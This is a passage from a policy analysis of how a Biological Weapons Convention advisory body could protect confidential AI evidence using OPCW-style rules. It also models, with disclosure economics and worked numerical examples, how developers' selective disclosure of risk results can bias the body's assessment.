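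Model weights would certainly be classified as Highly Protected. The most useful protection would be the rule against asking for more than a task requires, because the advisers could learn what they need by having someone else run the model, without receiving the weights. The other rules suit weights badly. The OPCW can return a chemical sample or have a laboratory destroy it, but nobody can prove that a file has no hidden copies. Censure and a lost pension are also trivial penalties compared with the value of a leading model.

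Managed access would work much better for a model with its safeguards removed. Two named specialists could use it under supervision at the developer's offices or a national institute, without phones, and leave the answers behind. The OPCW's definition of information includes anything a person learns by being present. Its staff must also give an analysis a higher classification if it is more sensitive than its sources, which would cover a dangerous answer assembled from harmless papers. But a model, unlike a document, can produce more hazardous information for as long as someone keeps asking, so the supervisor would have to watch every question. The developer would then probably learn what the advisers wanted to know, unless the test ran in a secure enclave.

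The classification system could also cover hazardous test questions, even those with no commercial value. The Highly Protected category includes information whose disclosure would seriously damage the treaty's aims, and helping someone make a biological weapon would clearly do that. But the OPCW's rules leave many decisions to the state that owns the information or that the information describes. Under the treaty annex, the OPCW may release any information if the state it refers to agrees, without a separate check on whether the information is dangerous. A BWC version would need a biosecurity specialist who could stop a release even when the owner had consented. It should also specify that member states have no automatic right to see the questions, since one of them might want a weapon.

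Results of trials with human participants would be the easiest to protect. The developer could remove the participants' names and any dangerous protocols, and most of what remained would be numbers. The OPCW's staff can mark a document paragraph by paragraph or put the secret parts in a confidential annex. Either method would let the advisers publish the design and main result while withholding the rest. Replacing the developer's name with a code would achieve little, because so few companies run such trials that readers could often guess the name.

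The rules would also let a company with a sympathetic government hand over a worrying trial result and then keep it out of the public report for years. Information from a state stays classified indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit, and only that state can agree to declassify it. The advisers should therefore agree on an expiry date for the classification before accepting the file, and disclose that they hold an unpublished trial.

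Incident records are the hardest of the five. They might describe customers who tried to use a model for dangerous work, like the scientists Anthropic blocked in September 2026. Limiting access to a few readers would help protect the customers' privacy and the company's detection methods. But the OPCW designed its rules mainly for states that supply information about themselves. If a BWC body copied those rules, a state whose scientists appeared in a record could get 30 days' notice before any staff member received clearance to read it. The body would also have to seek that state's written consent before releasing the record. The notice would give the state's government time to destroy evidence if it were guilty. Even an innocent government could reasonably complain that a foreign company had accused it in secret.

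The advisers would do better to ask for counts and anonymised summaries of incidents, such as how many serious attempts the company had found, how skilled the users were and what the model contributed. The company could give the users' names to the police or its own government. The advisers could not verify the summaries without the records, but a trusted institute could read a random sample of the records for them.

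### Staff and secure rooms in Geneva

The OPCW has an office for confidentiality and security, a classified computer network and separate internal auditors. The BWC's Implementation Support Unit would have only seven people, even with the new posts proposed in the draft. That is too few to run the OPCW's system, but the unit could manage a much smaller one if most of the sensitive material stayed where it was.

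| Evidence | Where it should stay | What the support unit would need |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | With the developer | A rule that it will not accept them |
| Model without safeguards | At the developer's offices or a national institute | Travel money and written terms for two specialists |
| Hazardous test questions | With the developer or institute that wrote them | Two biologists with clearance to read them there |
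| Results of human trials | In Geneva, with sensitive details in an annex | A records officer, a locked room, an encrypted computer with no network connection, and help from a statistician |
| Incident records | With the developer or the authorities | A part-time lawyer to check the anonymised summaries |

Handling even the trial results would take more people than the table suggests. Under the OPCW's rules, one person cannot both approve and make a copy of a Highly Protected document, and whoever audits the system must be independent of those who run it, so at least three people are needed. The support unit could train an existing staff member to approve copies and borrow an auditor from another part of the United Nations, so a single new post might be enough. A computer and a locked room would cost little compared with that person's salary.

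The Director-General's role would be harder to fill because the BWC has no equivalent official. The Director-General decides who needs to see a file, signs the secrecy agreements, investigates breaches and punishes staff. The chairperson of the advisory body could do some of this, but a part-time scientist nominated by one government would struggle to investigate an expert nominated by another. The states could instead give the job to a senior UN official in Geneva and let that official suspend an expert's access immediately.

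Someone would also need to sign a binding agreement with the developer, because the OPCW's rules deal with states. A temporary working group probably could not sign in its own name, but the individual experts could, as METR's staff might for an evaluation. The developer could then sue an expert who broke the agreement. University experts might reasonably refuse that risk unless their governments or the United Nations agreed to cover their legal costs.

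The 1999 protocol text sensibly barred the organisation from handling confidential information until states had approved the rules for doing so. Until the BWC's members approve such rules, the advisers should read confidential results at the developer's offices and bring no copies back to Geneva.

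## How selective disclosure biases an assessment

Even with excellent secrecy rules, a developer would choose which results to show the BWC's advisers. If it showed only the reassuring ones, the advisers could underestimate the risk even if every document they read was accurate. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly by modeling sellers who know more about a product than their customers do, and their first answer was optimistic.

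### Why silence should give the bad cases away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie about the number but may be as vague as they like. If the seller says there are at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Sellers know that buyers reason this way, so they state the true number.

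The same reasoning applies to AI developers. The developer with the safest model publishes its result. If the developer with the next safest model then stayed silent, its model would look worse than it is, so it publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the most dangerous model is silent, and others can infer from its silence how dangerous its model is.

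In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer, with "extreme skepticism", assumes that any data the salesman withholds are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

The result holds only if the seller cannot lie, the buyer can easily check the claim, and the buyer knows that the seller has the information. Milgrom's buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The BWC's advisers could not reliably verify such a statement from a company or easily check its account of a trial, and they might not know that the trial had taken place.

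Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only some of the data, and found that the salesman then shows the most favourable pieces. This matters for a body with ten days of meetings a year. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests, with risk scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it presents the five lowest, they will average about 0.14, although all 20 average 0.5. An adviser who thinks only five tests were run can't allow for this, but one who knows there were 20 can infer that the other 15 scores are higher than any of those shown.

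### When a silent developer may have no result

Milgrom suggested, but did not explore, a version in which the buyer doesn't know how much data the salesman has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, came to this problem by asking why company managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would not harm the business if released. A misuse test score with the hazardous details removed is a similar case. One explanation is that managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

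Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, found mathematically that disclosure is only partial. Managers publish good results and withhold bad ones, and outsiders cannot tell which silent managers are hiding something.

Suppose an advisory body is assessing the biological risk of 200 AI models. Each model's risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so the true average is 0.5. Developers have tested 150 of the models, so the probability that a developer has a result, p, is 0.75. Every developer wants to look safe, but no developer can fake a result or prove that it doesn't have one.

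A developer will publish its result if it is lower than the risk the body would assume from silence. Suppose the body assumes 0.67. Developers then publish the 100 results below 0.67 and withhold the 50 above it. The models without published results are the 50 whose results were withheld, which average 0.83, and 50 untested models, which average 0.5. Together they average 0.67, so the body's assumption is correct on average and no developer could do better by changing its decision.

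The same reasoning works for any value of p. If developers publish only results at or below a cut-off t, the models without published results have an average risk of (1 − pt²) / (2(1 − pt)). A developer whose result is at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this average equals t. That gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and therefore t = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p. When p is 0.75, t is 0.67.

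The body in this example never sees a third of the existing results, but its overall estimate is right. The half of the models with published results average 0.33, and the body assumes 0.67 for the other half, so its overall estimate is 0.5.

Now suppose the body feels unable to infer anything from silence, so it keeps its starting estimate of 0.5 for every model without a published result. Developers then publish only results below 0.5. The 75 published results average 0.25. The other 125 models actually average 0.65, but the body counts them as 0.5, and its overall estimate falls to 0.41. It also receives 25 fewer results, because developers know that it will penalize silence less.

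| Risk the body assumes for a silent model | Results published, out of 150 | Average published result | Body's overall estimate (truth: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, inferring nothing from silence | 75 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.67, the correct inference | 100 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1, the worst possible | 150 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

The last row shows the effect of extreme scepticism when some developers have no result to disclose. Developers disclose every result they have, but 50 untested models are treated as the most dangerous possible, so the estimate is too high.

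More testing helps a body that interprets developers' silence correctly, but it worsens the estimate of a body that infers nothing from silence. If developers had tested 99 per cent of the models, the first body would see every result up to 0.91. The second would still see results only up to 0.5, and its estimate would drop to 0.38.

### What secrecy rules can and cannot recover

Publishing can also harm a developer regardless of the result, for example by risking a leak to a competitor. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that combines such harm with the chance that a company has no information. With no harm and the numbers above, the equation gives the same cut-off of 0.67. If publishing harms a developer as much as looking 0.1 riskier would, the cut-off falls to 0.56, and developers publish about 84 results instead of 100.

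Perfect confidentiality would remove that disincentive and give the body about 16 of the 66 withheld results. The other 50 would stay hidden because they look bad. The proportions depend on invented numbers, but confidentiality rules can only recover results that were withheld over confidentiality concerns.

Companies sometimes publish bad news, which the simple model cannot explain. Bertomeu and colleagues tested their theory on managers' earnings forecasts and found that a substantial share were negative surprises. To explain these, they suppose that the cost of disclosure varies between companies and that outsiders cannot see it. A company might even face a penalty for silence, and would then publish results that make it look worse. The European Commission's power to fine AI developers could have this effect, but only on what developers tell the Commission.

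An independent test can also prompt a company to release a result it had withheld. Jung and Kwon noted that when investors learn bad news from another source, managers may respond by disclosing information showing that matters are not as bad as feared, which reveals that they had it all along. If a university published an alarming trial of a closed model and the developer replied within days with an older trial of its own that had less alarming results, the advisers would learn both the results and that the developer had withheld them. They should ask for the date of any study that a company produces in its own defence.

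### Do people discount silence enough?

People tend to be too trusting when others withhold information from them. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

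The senders' beliefs about the receivers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. The same mechanism produced the low estimate of 0.41 in the example. These results suggest that a developer would soon notice if an advisory body accepted nondisclosure without question.

The experiment was a simple game, and experts on a treaty committee might be warier than its players. But the experts would get much less feedback. A player can learn the hidden answer at once, while the reviewers of Tamiflu waited more than four years for Roche's full reports.

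Shoppers have made the same mistake with their own money. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in the United States before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994. Before then, low-fat dressings carried labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. Once every bottle had a label, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so some buyers had evidently not guessed that a dressing without a label was likely to be high in fat.

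However, a developer that does not disclose its results is not always hiding poor ones. Luca and Smith found that the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018). Another study cited by the blog found that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. An AI developer with a strong reputation might see no need to answer the advisory body, and a small university laboratory might lack the staff to do so. The advisers should therefore ask why a developer has not answered before deciding how harshly to judge it.

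### Could the advisers publish an adverse inference?

A correct inference about silent developers as a group can still be unfair to any one of them. In the example, the body is right to assume an average risk of 0.67 for the silent models, but half of them are untested, so if it accused every silent developer of hiding a bad result, half of its accusations would be false.

A consensus body would probably never draw an inference from silence. An inference about a named state would need the agreement of that state's own nominee if one sat on the committee. An inference about OpenAI or Anthropic would put the American nominee in much the same position. Russia already fears that groundless accusations about conflicts of interest could block the experts' work, and an accusation based on silence would be easier to call groundless.

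How much agreement the rules would require is unclear. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) reports that delegates discussed what "consensus" would mean in the advisory body's reports without reaching a firm conclusion. If consensus means that nobody objects, one member could have the inference removed. If a report can go ahead with a dissent attached, the inference could stay in, but the country concerned would dispute it in the same document.

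International bodies sometimes draw such conclusions about states. In 1999, ruling on a dispute between Brazil and Canada over aircraft subsidies, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a panel may draw adverse inferences when a government refuses to supply information. It also held that governments had a duty to answer the panel's requests. The BWC's draft creates no such duty, so a company that declined to answer would break no rule.

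The advisers could avoid accusing anyone by announcing a rule in advance. For example, they might advise states to plan on the assumption that any leading model without a reported result could substantially help a beginner. This would not imply anything about what the developer knows. A developer with an untested model would have a reason to test it, and a developer with a moderately bad result would have a reason to publish it. The rule would be hard on small developers that cannot afford a trial, so it should apply only to the most capable models. It would also have little effect unless governments acted on it.

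India's proposed compromise on conflicts of interest would do the opposite, because it would bar anyone from holding a missing statement against an expert. The body would have to treat silence as credulously as in the first row of the table. That might be tolerable for an expert's shareholdings, but the states should not copy the wording into any rule about evidence from developers.

### Publishing a range

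The advisers could also report what the evidence rules out, without guessing why some developers were silent. Suppose there are ten leading developers, and six report whether any of their models has crossed a threshold for biological risk. One says yes and five say no. The share of developers with such a model must then lie between 10 per cent, if none of the four silent developers has one, and 50 per cent, if all four do.

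The figure of about 17 per cent, one in six, is correct only for the developers that answered, and it would be careless to report it as the share of all developers that had crossed the threshold. The range is much less satisfying, but a sceptical member would find it hard to object to, because it follows from arithmetic and involves no accusation. It also shows how much cooperation helps, since each further answer narrows the range by ten percentage points.

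The experts could narrow the range themselves by assuming that developers that did not answer are at least as likely to have crossed the threshold as those that did. This would raise the bottom of the range from 10 to 17 per cent. The assumption is plausible, but the business school example is a reason not to treat it as certain. If the experts could not agree on it, they could print both ranges and say which one depends on the assumption.

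The range assumes that the six answers are accurate. If the advisers doubted one of the five reassuring reports, its upper end would rise to 60 per cent. The range also assumes that the developers mean the same thing by the threshold, but each currently defines its own. A count of developers does not measure danger either, because one widely available model could matter more than several that only a few customers can use.

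### When a source gains from alarm

The examples so far assume that the source wants to look safe. Milgrom's salesman reports whatever helps the sale, and a source that benefits from alarm will likewise withhold reassuring results. If such sources replaced the developers in the worked example and the body inferred nothing from silence, the sources would publish only results above 0.5. These results would average 0.75, and the body's overall estimate would rise to 0.59.

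Several of the advisers' likely sources could gain in this way. A defence laboratory may want a larger budget, and a company that sells DNA-screening software may want more customers. A state may want to embarrass a rival, as many governments suspected in the case of Iraq. Academic researchers have milder incentives in the same direction, because journals are more likely to be interested in a model that helped novices than in one that didn't.

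A developer can have reasons to overstate its model's risks as well as to understate them. It wants regulators to think the model safe but investors to think it powerful, and a finding that the model could replace a specialist may help persuade investors. A company that keeps its weights private may also benefit if fear of misuse leads governments to restrict open-weight competitors. These incentives do not show that a particular warning is false, but they mean the advisers cannot assume that every company understates the risk. The advisers need to know what each source stands to gain before deciding how to interpret what it has not disclosed.

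Hearing from both sides helps most when both have the same evidence. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so someone will want to publish the results whether they are reassuring or alarming. With a closed model, the developer may be the only party that has the results. If it discloses them selectively, critics can question its account but cannot supply the results it left out.

### What each remedy repairs

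| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every evaluation run | Doubt about whether a silent developer has a result | The content of the results, and the choice not to test |
| Identical questions to all developers | Answers that cover only each company's best subjects | False or vague answers |
| Recorded refusals | Confusion between "declined", "never tested" and "never asked" | The missing information |
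| Graded sources | Weak evidence that readers take for strong | Gaps where no good evidence exists |
| Random choice of tests | The developer's choice of which results to show | Tests missing from the list |
| Published minority views | Doubts that consensus would remove from the report | Evidence that no member has seen |

In theory, the list helps most, because it restores the condition that makes unravelling work. If the advisers know that a developer ran a trial, the developer can no longer pretend to have no result. In the worked example, a complete list would identify the 50 untested models, and the developers of the other 150 would have good reason to publish.

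But a developer that has to list its trials could skip one if it expects a bad result. The company would then know less about its own model, which is worse than keeping the result secret. The advisers can partly guard against this by asking every developer the same questions, such as whether it has measured how much its model helps beginners in a laboratory. Readers could then compare an answer of "we have not tested this" with other companies' answers.

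A list also lets the advisers choose tests at random. Suppose it contains 20 tests, three of which had worrying results. A developer that picks five to show can easily avoid all three. If the advisers draw five at random and ask for the full results, they have a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three, or 89 per cent if they draw ten. The developer could refuse to release a test they had drawn, but the advisers could then record which test it withheld. Someone with access to the company's files, such as an embedded evaluator, would have to check that the list was complete.

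Recording refusals requires nobody's cooperation and fits existing BWC practice. The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft already asks the Implementation Support Unit to publish factual information on which states submit confidence-building reports, the voluntary annual returns about their biological activities. A similar record for developers would show each question, its date and whether the company had answered, declined or said it had no result. The draft also proposes an online platform for voluntary transparency measures. The platform would collect lessons from states' own activities, but the states could agree to post the developers' answers there too.

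A refusal table can be useful even though it carries no penalty. In the debate on conflict-of-interest statements, Italy's delegate argued that damage to the credibility of an expert and of the nominating state was itself a significant safeguard, according to the United Nations transcript. A developer that sells to governments also has a reputation to protect. The table would have less effect on a developer that doesn't sell to governments.

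Grading the evidence would stop readers from giving a company's talk the same weight as a repeated experiment. In medicine, reviewers who use the GRADE system for rating evidence can lower their confidence in a set of studies if they suspect that others went unpublished. The advisers could likewise give a finding about AI a lower grade if it relied on results a developer had selected. They would have to avoid quietly dropping every low-graded finding, because the highest-graded studies will often concern open or outdated models, and a report based only on those would have its own selection bias.

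Outside evaluators could grade material that the advisers cannot see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much of such a review to publish, from nothing to detailed reporting. Announcing only that a review took place might make developers more willing to take part, but outsiders would not learn what the evaluators found. A standard rating would help readers compare developers and track changes, provided the reviews had similar scope and methods. It would also prevent a company from describing its result in vague, flattering terms.

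If 24 committee members think a company's evidence is too selective and one objects, the agreed text may leave the problem out, and readers will take the omission as reassurance. Publishing both the majority and minority views prevents this, but it also lets governments use their nominees to repeat national positions. The chairperson could ask dissenters to name the missing result that would settle the matter, such as the unpublished outcome of a registered trial. The next year's committee could then ask the company for it.
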